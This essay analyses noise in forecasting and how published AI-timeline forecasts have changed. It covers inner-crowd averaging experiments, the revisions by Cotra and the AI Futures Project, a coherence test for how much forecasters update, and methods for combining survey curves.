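Noise reduction was the largest contributor every time. This was surprising for training, which was meant to correct biases. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the training helped people translate a vague hunch such as "very likely" into a number more consistently. The result for superforecasters is less surprising, since nobody with very noisy forecasts could have reached the top 2%.

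For these forecasts, 50% is roughly an upper limit on the share of error due to mood and other occasion noise. The true share could be far lower, because Satopää and colleagues count much more as noise than variation from day to day. The forecaster who watched the wrong coin would give the same answer an hour later, so her noise isn't occasion noise. Nor is the noise from someone who is always more excitable than her colleagues. In their model, everyone in a group is interchangeable, so it can't separate lasting differences between people from changes within one person. The model also counts overconfidence as noise, and the researchers acknowledge that the noise term could include other effects they left out.

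### Guessing twice

Experiments with repeated guesses come closer to isolating occasion noise. In 2008 the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight general knowledge questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then unexpectedly asked for a second, different answer to each. Some people gave it immediately and others three weeks later.

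Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, repeated the experiment with psychology students, after registering their plan in advance. The table shows the mean squared error in both studies, where lower is better:

| Study and timing of second guess | People | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler, immediately | 255 | 555 | 638 | 508 |
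| Vul and Pashler, after three weeks | 173 | 542 | 610 | 447 |
| Steegen and colleagues, immediately | 471 | 589 | 615 | 541 |
| Steegen and colleagues, after three weeks | 140 | 517 | 589 | 467 |

In every row, the second guess was less accurate than the first, but the average of the two was more accurate than either. People evidently hadn't looked up the answers between guesses, or their second guesses would have improved. Averaging helps because the two guesses are sometimes wrong in opposite directions.

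Averaging one's own answers improves accuracy, but only slightly. In the immediate condition of the replication, the typical miss (the square root of the mean squared error) was about 24 percentage points for the first guess and 23 for the average.

The benefit of waiting three weeks is less clear. In the original study, the delay significantly increased the gain from averaging compared with the first guess, but not compared with the second. Steegen and colleagues found the opposite pattern.

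### The error of an average

*The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) used far more data. At the end of 2013, 2014 and 2015, a Dutch casino chain invited visitors to guess how many small objects were in a large container shaped like a champagne glass. The closest guess won €100,000, shared if there was a tie. The three competitions drew about 1.2 million guesses, and each year around 60,000 people guessed more than once.

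To see what averaging can achieve, it helps to split the error of a single guess into three parts:

error = *μ* + *u* + *v*

Here *μ* is the bias that everyone shares, such as a general tendency to guess too low. The person's own lasting bias, *u*, makes her guess higher or lower than other people every time. The noise, *v*, is different on each occasion. If *τ*² is the variance of *u* across people and *σ*² is the variance of *v*, and the noise on different occasions is independent, then the expected squared error after averaging *n* guesses is

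*μ*² + *τ*² + *σ*²/*n* for *n* guesses from one person, and

*μ*² + (*τ*² + *σ*²)/*n* for one guess each from *n* people.

Averaging one person's repeated guesses reduces the noise but not her bias. Averaging guesses from different people also cancels out their personal biases, but neither method removes the bias they all share.

Van Dolder and van den Assem estimated that *τ*² was about twice *σ*², so people's lasting biases mattered more than their noise. Setting the two formulas equal, with infinitely many guesses in the first, shows that an unlimited number of guesses from one person is as good as one guess each from 1 + *σ*²/*τ*², or about 1.5, people. Even when the researchers allowed for very long gaps between guesses, the number stayed just under 2. Averaging one's guess with one other person's was therefore slightly better than averaging any number of one's own.

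For AI timelines, the advantage of averaging across people is probably even larger. Everyone in the casino looked at the same glass, whereas AI forecasters differ in what they have read, which trends they trust and what they think intelligence requires. Suppose that in log-odds (a scale explained below) lasting differences between forecasters have a standard deviation of 1.5 and the noise in each forecaster's answers has a standard deviation of 0.5. The average of unlimited answers from one forecaster would then be only about as accurate as the average of single answers from 1.1 people.

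This comparison is about accuracy, but a forecaster may also want an estimate that doesn't depend on the day she made it. Averaging her own answers does help with that.

### A forecaster who averages four days

The invented forecaster from the start gave a 35% chance of the milestone by 2032. Suppose 35% is her settled view, the average of the answers she would give if we asked her many times without new evidence. Her answer on a particular day is a bit higher or lower.

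This noise is easiest to describe in log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), because adding noise on this scale cannot push a probability below 0% or above 100%. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 35% has log-odds of about −0.62. Suppose her day-to-day noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, a made-up number because nobody has measured it.

On about two days out of three, her log-odds will be between −1.12 and −0.12, so her answer will be between about 25% and 47%. On about one day in twenty, it will be below 17% or above 59%.

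Now suppose she answers on four independent days and averages the log-odds. The standard deviation of the average is 0.5/√4, or 0.25. Two times out of three, the result will be between about 30% and 41%. Her range has shrunk from 22 percentage points to 11, and she would need sixteen days to halve it again.

Noise of this size also shifts her median year. Suppose it moves her whole curve up or down by 0.5 in log-odds, and we draw straight lines between the points of the curve. Her settled median is 2036, but it will be about 2033 on a day when everything seems close and about 2042 on a day when everything seems far off. The shift is larger in the later direction because her curve is flatter after 2036.

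But her settled view may be wrong. If a perfect reading of the evidence would give 20%, her bias in log-odds is about 0.77. The expected squared error of one answer is then 0.77² + 0.5², or about 0.84. Averaging four days reduces this to about 0.65, but averaging over any number of days can't reduce it below 0.59, because her average would settle at 35%.

The scale on which she averages makes little difference here, but it can matter a lot for very small probabilities. If she says 2% one day and 1 in 10,000 another day, the ordinary average is about 1%, while averaging the log-odds gives about 0.14%. In the casino data, where a few people guessed enormous numbers, van Dolder and van den Assem found that averaging logarithms worked much better. In 2013 the glass held 12,564 pearls. The ordinary average of the guesses was nearly 75,000, while averaging their logarithms gave about 10,000. This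 doesn't prove that log-odds are the best scale for probabilities, but it is a reason for caution with ordinary averages when the answers differ by factors of a hundred.

### How long to wait between answers

The calculation for four days is based on the assumption that each day's noise is independent, which is unlikely for four days in a row. A person who is gloomy on Monday may still be gloomy on Tuesday, and she will probably remember her Monday answer.

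The casino guesses suggest that the time between answers can matter a lot. When people entered two guesses at the same time, averaging them reduced the squared error by 16–18% compared with a typical single guess. When the guesses were more than five weeks apart, the reduction was about 30%. The correlation between a person's two guesses fell from more than 0.8 to about 0.5. Van Dolder and van den Assem estimated that the part of the similarity that fades with time halves about every eight days.

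People chose when to guess again, so those who waited may have differed from those who didn't. They could also have talked to other visitors between guesses. Still, the pattern was similar in all three years, and the samples were much larger than in the experiments with general knowledge questions.

If all of our forecaster's noise faded at the same rate, averaging her answers from four consecutive days would help little. The average would fall between about 25% and 46%, a range barely narrower than a single answer's. With four weeks between answers, it would fall between about 29% and 41%, nearly as narrow a range as fully independent days would give.

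The evidence about AI can change while a forecaster waits to answer again. The number of pearls in the glass was the same in week seven as in week one, but a lot can happen in AI in three months. If she averages an answer from September with one from December, she gives weight to a view she formed before she knew about the autumn's results. The longer she waits for the noise in her first answer to fade, the more out of date that answer may become. When AI is moving quickly, a gap of a week or two may be a reasonable compromise, though that is only a guess. She could also write down what she has learned since the previous answer, and start a new average after any news that she thinks should change her mind.

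### Arguing against the first answer

Instead of waiting, people can try to make their second answer more independent by thinking about the question differently. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, asked 101 students to date 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity, and then to date them all again. About half the students just made a second estimate. The others were told to "assume that your first estimate is off the mark", think of reasons why, decide whether it was more likely too early or too late, and then give a new date.

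Averaging the two dates reduced the typical error by 0.3% for students who simply repeated the exercise and by 4.1% for those who argued against themselves. Averaging a student's first date with another student's reduced it by 7.1%. Of the 50 students who argued against themselves, 36 became more accurate and 12 became less accurate.

The advantage seems to come from errors in opposite directions. If the true date is 1800 and a student guesses 1810 and then 1820, the average is off by 15 years, no better than picking one of the guesses at random. If she guesses 1810 and then 1780, the average is off by only 5 years. A student's two dates fell on opposite sides of the truth 7.9% of the time when the student simply guessed again, 13.6% when the second guess took an opposing view, and 17.6% when the second date came from another student.

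Other researchers then reanalyzed the data and disputed the benefit of the special instructions. Students who just repeated the task gave exactly the same date in 20% of cases, compared with 1% for those who took an opposing view. The difference in accuracy between the two groups disappeared under a measure that didn't depend on how often people repeated their answers. Herzog and Hertwig (2013) replied in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*. They accepted that the advantage depends on the measure, but argued that repeated answers shouldn't be set aside, because the purpose of the instructions is to get people to reconsider.

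I find this defense fairly convincing for AI timelines. A forecaster who has published a median year is likely to repeat it from memory, and then averaging her answers achieves nothing, so something has to make her think again. However, the instructions may make her answers more varied without making their average more accurate, and the disputed data can't rule that out.

A related method is to make the second estimate from someone else's point of view. In *On an effective and efficient method for exploiting the wisdom*, averaging the two estimates improved accuracy for 93 of 150 people in one experiment and 24 of 28 in another, but was no more accurate than averaging the estimates of two different people.

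Applying these methods to AI timelines could introduce a new framing effect. If someone asks a forecaster only why AGI might take longer than she thinks, she will come up with obstacles, and support theory predicts that her dates will move later. Herzog and Hertwig avoided this by letting people decide which way they had erred. A forecaster could also make one estimate after listing reasons for an earlier date and another after listing reasons for a later one, then average the two.

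### Experts who always give the same answer

Practice can remove the variation that averaging depends on. In *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected* (2021), Fiechter and Kornell showed people 50 to 100 asterisks and asked how many they had seen. Without training, people got more accurate estimates by averaging their own answers. In a second experiment, participants first did 12 practice rounds and were told the right answer each time. They became much more accurate, and their answers varied so little that averaging them no longer helped, though averaging across people still did. Fiechter and Kornell suggest that experts should consult others instead of asking themselves repeatedly.

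This doesn't necessarily mean that people who have thought about AI timelines for years will show little occasion noise. The participants became consistent by finding out how many asterisks there really were, and no one has practiced predicting the arrival of AGI and then seen the right answer. An AI expert may give the same date every time because she has a stable view of the evidence, or because she remembers the date she gave last time. If she is remembering, we would learn little from her consistency about how noisy her judgment was when she first chose that date.

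To measure the noise directly, researchers could ask a few hundred forecasters the same timeline question twice, about a week apart, and mix it with other questions so that people are less likely to recall their first answer. If the noise in the two answers is independent, the difference between them has a variance of 2*σ*², so dividing the standard deviation of the differences by √2 gives *σ*. A standard deviation of 0.7 in log-odds, for instance, would mean day-to-day noise of about 0.5, as in the invented example.

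News that moved everyone in the same direction would show up in the average difference, and the researchers could subtract it. The effects of different people's reading that week would be harder to subtract, and would make the noise look larger than it is. Remembered answers and moods that lasted all week would make it look smaller. Even a rough estimate would be useful, because if the noise turned out to be 0.1 instead of 0.5, a settled view of 35% would usually come out between 33% and 37%. Forecasters would then have little reason to average their own answers.

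## How individual forecasters' published timelines have moved

Nobody has run that repeat test, but some forecasters have published their timelines for years and explained most of the changes. These records can show how much of a change the forecaster attributes to news about AI, and how much to a new model or a different idea of the milestone. They can't isolate day-to-day noise, because new evidence arrived between statements. Two of the most detailed records come from Ajeya Cotra and the AI Futures Project.

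### Cotra's move from 2050 to 2040

Cotra forecasts "transformative AI", roughly meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She did most of the work on her computing-power model by mid-2020 and published new probabilities two years later:

| Probability of transformative AI | Year, as of 2020 | Year, as of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2032 | 2026 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
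| 35% | not given | 2036 |
| 50% | about 2050 | about 2040 |
| 60% | 2064 | 2050 |

Her probability of transformative AI arriving by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, which roughly triples the odds (0.35/0.65 divided by 0.15/0.85). As she noted, this means that what she had seen and worked out since 2020 should be three times as likely in a world where it arrives by then as in one where it doesn't.

She gave seven reasons for the change, roughly in order of importance. The first was that she now required less of the AI. In 2020 she had pictured a system that could do almost everything remote workers do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research, because the resulting AI developers could quickly build the rest. If people alone would need ten more years to build an AI scientist, AI developers that made the field ten times as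 fast would cut that to one year. This is a new argument about the same event if the milestone is defined by its effect on the world, but a switch to an easier event if it is defined by what the AI can do.

Next, she had come to doubt that the first transformative systems would need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. She also gave more weight to the possibility that language models would only have to grow to about the size of a brain, which she had considered before but found less salient. Fourth, she expected profitable AI to attract more research money and speed up progress. Last, she corrected her estimate of how much computing power a dollar bought in 2020, which had been too low by a factor of nearly ten.

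Only her fifth and sixth reasons were new evidence about how well AI worked. Deep learning had kept improving with scale, and progress on some benchmarks had beaten forecasters' predictions. The continued improvement with scale changed her forecast only modestly, because she had already given it an 80% chance in her model.

Most of the ten-year shift seems to have come from reconsidering the question. A good argument she had overlooked is a reason to change her mind, so this kind of shift isn't the same as noise. But if two years of reflection can move a median by a decade, the 2020 median probably depended a lot on which arguments she had thought of by then.

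Cotra also described a pressure to revise her timelines slowly, because a big revision would make her earlier reasoning look worse. She described a pressure to shorten them too, because most of her friends expected AI soon and she kept hearing that her timelines were too long and almost never that they were too short. She wrote that much of the variance in stated timelines is "messy psychological stuff".

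### The dip in the late 2020s

Readers worked out how much probability Cotra's 2022 numbers gave to each year, and found an odd pattern:

| Period | Probability in the period | Percentage points per year |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2022 to 2026 | 10% | about 2.5 |
| 2026 to 2030 | 5% | 1.25 |
| 2030 to 2036 | 20% | 3.3 |
| 2036 to 2040 | 15% | 3.75 |
| 2040 to 2050 | 10% | 1 |

The yearly probability halves after 2026 and then nearly triples after 2030. One reader suggested moving the 10% date to 2027 or 2028, and another suggested lowering the probability for 2026 to 5%. Either change would make the yearly probability rise steadily until 2040.

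Someone, almost certainly Cotra since the estimate was hers, replied that 10% by 2026 did seem a bit too high. They were tempted to move the date to 2027 or 2028, but added that this kind of intuition was "likely to change quickly from day to day". This matches Cotra's remark about getting different answers on different days.

The numbers don't break any rule of probability, because the cumulative curve never falls, though one reader called them less than coherent. A person could believe in the dip. Another reader pointed out that growth in computing power might reach its limit before 2026, which would make the years before then unusually promising. But someone who believed in the dip would also need a reason for the rise after 2030.

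The dip may instead reflect the format effect from the researcher surveys, in which people who named years for set probabilities gave earlier dates than people who gave probabilities for set years. Cotra gave the 2026 date, which is the one that looks too early, while describing the years over which her probability climbed from 10% to 60%, so she was naming years for set probabilities. For 2036, she gave a probability for a year she had already picked to check someone else's 2016 claim about the next 20 years. One person's curve is very little evidence for this explanation.

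Readers also questioned the sharp drop in yearly probability after 2040. Cotra's numbers implied a 23% chance of transformative AI in the next four years if it hadn't arrived by 2036 (15 points out of the remaining 65), but only a 20% chance in the next ten years if it hadn't arrived by 2040.

This time there was an argument for the pattern. Spending on AI was growing fast from a low base, and by the 2040s it would be too high to keep growing at that rate, so each further year would add less. A reader accepted this but replied that the slowdown might not come right around 2040, and that spreading it over many possible dates would smooth the curve. The reader seems right, but the drop still reflects a belief about the world that people could dispute, whereas nobody fully explained the dip.

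### What went wrong in her model

By 2026, even the 2040 median looked late to many forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* looked back at Cotra's "biological anchors" model. The model's dates depend on how fast effective computing power grows, meaning raw computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms.

Cotra's model and a 2023 successor by Tom Davidson projected that effective computing power would grow 3.6-fold a year. John Crox later compared this with measured data and found 10.7-fold growth a year. The projections were close on spending and the price of computing. The big error was in algorithmic efficiency, which grew about threefold a year instead of the projected 1.3-fold.

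By a rough calculation, growing through the model's range of around twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold a year and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. When Crox put the measured numbers into Davidson's version, its median moved from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra had relied mainly on one study, in which the computing power needed for an image-recognition task halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. She lowered that rate because she expected slower progress on a broad task than on a narrow benchmark, but warned that there was "massive room for judgment" in this step. Without her adjustment, the rough calculation would have given about 18 years instead of 22. She had also told readers that she'd spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

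Her readers could change the inputs, but Astral Codex Ten points out that her analysis still gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as the current median. Marius Hobbhahn, another researcher, had criticized the model as overconfident because it treated important inputs as fixed numbers instead of uncertain ones.

Cotra has continued to revise her views. In January 2026 she forecast that by the end of the year, the best AI would complete half of the software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours, with a 60% range from 15 to 40 hours. Less than two months later, the measured task length had risen from about 5 hours to about 12, as she reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The new measurement was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours, but she already thought her forecast was much too conservative.

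Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, warned that a change of definition can double or triple the median for people with short timelines. In her own milestones, AI research reaches "adequacy" when AI could make some progress without humans, however slowly, and "parity" when removing the AI would slow research more than removing the humans. She expected adequacy within a couple of years and thought parity might take another couple, so her estimate of when AI will be able to do AI research roughly doubles if that means parity rather than adequacy. She told Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* that AI able to survive and maintain itself without any people was more likely than not within ten years.

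METR, where she now works, reported in November 2026 that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before. In her latest statement, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) wrote that if the acceleration feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. This shouldn't count as a median forecast of 2027, because it describes what follows from a simple assumption, not how likely she thinks the assumption is.

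### The AI Futures Project before and after AI 2027

The AI Futures Project has published an even longer record. It covers the medians of Daniel Kokotajlo and his coauthor Eli Lifland for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The forecasts up to January 2026 come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, and the April row applies the shift of about a year and a half in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026):

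| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's biggest change came before the table starts, when his median moved from about 2050 in early 2020 to 2030 that November. GPT-3, a much more capable language model than its predecessors, came out in between, but the two dates are also for different events. The 2050 date is for human-level machine intelligence, and is a guess based on the 40% chance he gave it of arriving by 2040. The 2030 date is for a "point of no return", which could come before AGI. We therefore can't tell how much of the 20-year difference came from him changing his mind.

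Lifland doesn't remember exactly why he moved to 2038, though he suspects it was because progress was faster than he had expected. He also doesn't remember why he moved to 2035 in mid-2024, but thinks it was at least partly because he had been spending time with people who had shorter timelines. He may have learned from good arguments they made, or responded to social pressure of the kind Cotra described.

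After *AI 2027* came out, both medians moved later, for different reasons. Kokotajlo thought progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario. When he moved his median to the end of 2029, he cited a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, noted that the length of task AI could complete was doubling every 135 days, compared with about 210 days historically. Evidence should move a forecast according to how it compares with what the forecaster expected, not with the past. The faster doubling could therefore still be a reason for longer timelines, because Greenblatt had thought there were decent arguments for much faster progress in 2025 than this.

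Lifland's forecast moved from 2031 to 2035 largely because his group's modeling changed. He moved to 2033 partly because the group had corrected errors in its timelines model, then to 2035 when a new model gave later dates.

### A shift that the press made larger

In early 2026 several newspapers correctly reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast, but AI Futures Project complained that the articles compared the wrong numbers. When *AI 2027* appeared, Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2027 and his median was 2028. The rest of the team had later medians, and Astral Codex Ten had suggested treating the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed. Some articles compared Kokotajlo's old most likely year with his new median. If we treat a year given without a month as the middle of that year, as the group does, this comparison makes a shift of about two and a half years look like three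 and a half.

Several articles also used a third kind of number, a date from the group's website that came from running its new model with every input set at the median. Suppose that AGI needs two breakthroughs, that each has an even chance of happening by 2030, and that neither affects the other. A run with median inputs puts both in 2030, so AGI arrives in 2030. But the chance that both have happened by then is only 25%, so the median arrival date for AGI is later. The website also used Lifland's inputs by default, but the newspapers reported the result as Kokotajlo's view.

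The group accepted that it hadn't reported its old medians and new most likely years very prominently. By then, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) had added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 was their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

### Three updates in 2026

In April, the group announced that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast for an automated coder, not AGI, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group bases this forecast on the length of tasks that AI can complete, and he had changed two important inputs. He now thought this length doubled every 4 months instead of every 5.5, and that an automated coder would have to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person one year instead of three.

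If we assume a constant doubling time, late 2029 was about 8.4 doublings away at the start of the year. The faster doubling alone would move the date to about October 2028, and the lower requirement alone would move it to early 2029. Together they give spring 2028, close to his published date. The full model is more complicated, so these dates only approximate the effect of each change.

The two changes also have different support. Much of the faster doubling time came from new measurements, and some came from reanalyzing old data. The lower requirement was a judgment, which AI Futures Project attributes to the "impressiveness" of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. Another person could have been just as impressed without lowering the requirement.

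In the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a forecaster (evidently Greenblatt) wrote that his timelines were between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After looking at his numbers more closely, he decided that they were close to Lifland's. He added, "My views aren't that stable on reflection".

In August the forecasts became slightly earlier, and the question changed. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead, was the first update to say clearly that the dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Until then some of the forecasters had assumed this and others apparently hadn't. Anyone who thinks governments might slow AI down should give an earlier date under the new assumption, even with no new evidence.

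Forecasts moved much more in November. From METR's report on Anthropic, the group estimated that AI was progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by then at under 4%. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, which is roughly when a company would prefer AI alone to the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. The group also gives a 35–65% chance of AGI before 2028, whereas Lifland's median in January was 2035.

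To update the model, the group ran many simulated futures and kept only those that matched METR's estimate. Among these, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Filtering simulations this way is standard conditioning, but the result depends on the few simulations to which the model had given almost no probability. A model that gave so little probability to METR's estimate may also be wrong in other ways. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

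It is reasonable to see this as learning, because the group had published its expectations beforehand and the surprise was large and specific. Other forecasters moved in the same direction, and *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects their reactions. But they were all reacting to one report, so their agreement doesn't make the report more reliable. Cotra notes that METR redacted most of the evidence its investigators found most informative. Forecasters also didn't all react the same way. In a debate later that month, Kokotajlo put the chance of AI outperforming every human expert before 2029 above 50%, while the researcher Ege Erdil put it at about 20% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

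### Telling excess movement from learning

A list of good reasons doesn't prove that someone changed her mind by the right amount, since people can usually find a reason afterwards. Augenblick and Rabin's test avoids this problem because it uses only the probabilities. For a coherent forecaster, the expected sum of the squared changes in her probability *p* equals the expected fall in *p*(1 − *p*).

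The proof is short. If her probability goes from *p* to *q*, the movement is (*q* − *p*)² and the fall in uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*). Subtract the fall from the movement, and the result simplifies to

(2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*).

If she expects to change her mind in a particular direction, she should have done so already. So the average value of *q* should be *p*, and the average of the whole expression should be zero. The expression is positive when she moves a little toward 50% and negative when she moves away from it, so the test detects a habit of drifting back toward 50%.

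Starting from 50%, her uncertainty is 0.25 and can't fall below zero, so her expected total movement can't exceed 0.25. Seven swings between 40% and 60% produce a total movement of 7 × 0.2² = 0.28. That is more than a coherent forecaster should expect, but far too little to fail the test on its own. If a hundred forecasters swung like this, we'd have good evidence of excess movement. Augenblick and Rabin's rule of thumb is to use the ordinary version of their test only when total movement is at least 3, which would take eleven records like this one.

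Occasion noise increases the total movement. If each stated probability has independent noise with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, every restatement adds about 2 × 0.1², or 0.02, to the expected movement. A forecaster who reported monthly would accumulate nearly the full 0.25 in a year without learning anything.

Cotra's record is far too short to test for coherence. Her probability for 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, a movement (squared change) of 0.04, and her uncertainty, p(1 − p), rose by 0.10 instead of falling. But a coherent forecaster who starts at 15% can have up to a 43% chance (15/35) of reaching 35% at some point, so one such change isn't suspicious.

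The test is hard to apply to Kokotajlo and Lifland because it requires probabilities for a fixed event, and they have mostly published median years. They could solve this by including the probability of the same event in every update, such as AGI by the end of 2030, with the same definition of AGI and the same assumption about slowdowns.

AI Futures Project said, as the theory requires, that a year of new data should on average make its forecast more certain, "or else we're messing something up". But it said uncertainty could easily rise in a particular year, especially if AGI seemed further away and the probability spread over more years.

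The test can also miss a forecaster who moves too slowly. From 2021 to April 2025, Lifland's recorded median moved earlier five times, from 2060 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and then 2031. He may have been responding to new evidence each time, or he may have taken four years to adjust fully to the fact that AI was improving faster than he'd thought. Augenblick and Rabin show that people who underreact to evidence move too little for the certainty they gain. To catch slow updating, researchers could check whether a forecaster's last change predicts the next one. Again they would need many forecasters, because five changes by one person are weak evidence.

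### How much explicit models help

A model written as equations gives the same answer every day if the inputs are the same. It also lets other people find mistakes. Crox could trace most of Cotra's error to one number because she had published that number. Nobody could have done that if she had published only a median of 2050.

A model's forecast still depends on the inputs people choose. One forecaster, apparently Kokotajlo, has recalled going through Cotra's spreadsheet at the time and changing each input to what he thought was right. The same equations then gave a median of around 2030, twenty years earlier than Cotra's.

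The August update from the AI Futures Project includes a simple model that shows how sensitive the result can be. It uses "coding uplift", how many times faster software engineers work with AI's help, and assumes that the uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25 doublings. That is 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in about May 2028. The table changes one input at a time:

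| Changed input | Arrival of an automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 4 months | January 2028 |
| Doubling time of 6 months | about October 2028 |
| Uplift today of 4, as in a survey of Anthropic staff | autumn 2027 |
| Uplift today of 1.04, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound | spring 2030 |

The model's forecast is fairly steady if a forecaster's estimate of the doubling time varies by a month from day to day, but much less steady if she is unsure how useful AI already is.

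The inputs to a forecast can depend on framing too. An engineer might say that AI saves her 40% of her time, which means she works about 1.67 times as fast, but answer 3 if asked how many times faster she works. Those two answers would lead to forecast arrival dates for the automated coder about eight months apart. Nobody seems to have tested whether engineers are this inconsistent, but on many other questions people have contradicted themselves when asked for the answer in a different format.

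A forecaster can also choose inputs that lead to the date she already believes. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* warns that this may have happened subconsciously. The three forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, except that Lifland saw the simple model's output before he set his uplift inputs. Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, based on task length, uplift and company revenue, gave him nearly the same date, and he became somewhat more confident. But the methods weren't independent, because he had chosen the inputs for all three. He still moved his forecast in November.

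Most of these forecasters then adjust the model's output. In January Lifland's forecast for the automated coder was a year and a half later than his model's, and his forecast for AGI was a year and a half earlier. In August Halstead lowered the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, because 70% felt too confident. These adjustments can be sensible. In 2025 Lifland distrusted a model that predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, so he forecast 2030 instead, which he later thought was closer. But adjusting the output brings back the unaided judgment that the model was meant to limit.

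Even checking a forecast against events takes some judgment. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI was advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace when they averaged over categories. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, and taking the median gave 84%.

Forecasters who use models could make their revisions easier to interpret by running last quarter's inputs through the new model and the new inputs through the old one. If last quarter's inputs give a median two years different in the new model, the change in equations caused that shift, and readers could ask whether the new equations are better. To measure noise in the inputs, forecasters could estimate them again a week later without looking at their first estimates, and give each one in two formats, such as months per doubling and growth per year.

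## Combining answers across framings: a reanalysis of the 2023 survey

A forecaster who answers in two formats ends up with two curves, and so does a survey team that words its question in two ways. One remedy is to combine the curves. In 2024 Adamczewski did this with the 2023 survey of AI researchers, merging the answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) with those about full automation of labor (FAOL). The table shows his merged curve below the two separate ones, which he calculated with the survey team's original method:

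| Curve | Rule for combining people | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL merged | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

In the last column, the merged curve reaches 80% seven years before the HLMI curve, even though half its weight comes from the much later FAOL answers. This happens because Adamczewski also changed the rule for combining respondents' answers from the mean to the median.

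### From three answers to a curve

Each respondent had given only three points, and which three depended on the question and its format. To compare what they all thought about 2048, Adamczewski first had to draw a curve through each person's points.

The survey team had used gamma distributions for this. A gamma distribution has two adjustable numbers, so it can match any two of a person's points but usually not all three. Poor fits tended to match two points well and miss the third badly. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. The original method minimized squared errors in probability, so it counted this as a miss of only ten percentage points, even though the respondent's odds were 9 to 1 and the curve's were several thousand to 1.

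Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points. The combined result barely changed, either with these or with several other families of curve he tried. Most of the original fits had been acceptable, though he writes that he doesn't fully understand why the effect was so small. Because it was small, it is less of a worry that his flexible curves are proprietary. He published the fitted curves and his code, so other people can repeat the analysis.

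Far fewer people had answered about FAOL than about HLMI, so he then drew repeatedly from the FAOL answers until the two questions had equal weight. Each FAOL respondent therefore counts a little more than twice. The two answer formats needed no such correction for HLMI, because each had received almost the same number of answers.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging years

Given a curve for each person, an analyst can either pick a year and combine everyone's probabilities for it, or pick a probability and combine the years when each person's curve reaches it.

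Averaging forecasters' probabilities can give a very different result from averaging their years. If one forecaster spreads her probability evenly over 2030 to 2040 and another spreads his evenly over 2060 to 2070, averaging their probabilities gives a 50% chance of arrival in each of those decades. Averaging their years gives a curve that runs from 2045 to 2055, when both think arrival is impossible. The mean date is 2050 either way. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, notes that the two methods give the same mean in general, and that averaging years tends to give the narrower, more confident curve.

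A narrower curve can be an improvement. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) explains that if every forecaster is well calibrated, averaging their probabilities produces a curve that is too wide. But if they are all overconfident, averaging their years can produce an overconfident curve. The paper suggests testing which method works better for each application, and also tries averaging at an angle between the two. Nobody can run that test for AI timelines yet. Most applications still average probabilities, according to work cited in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026).

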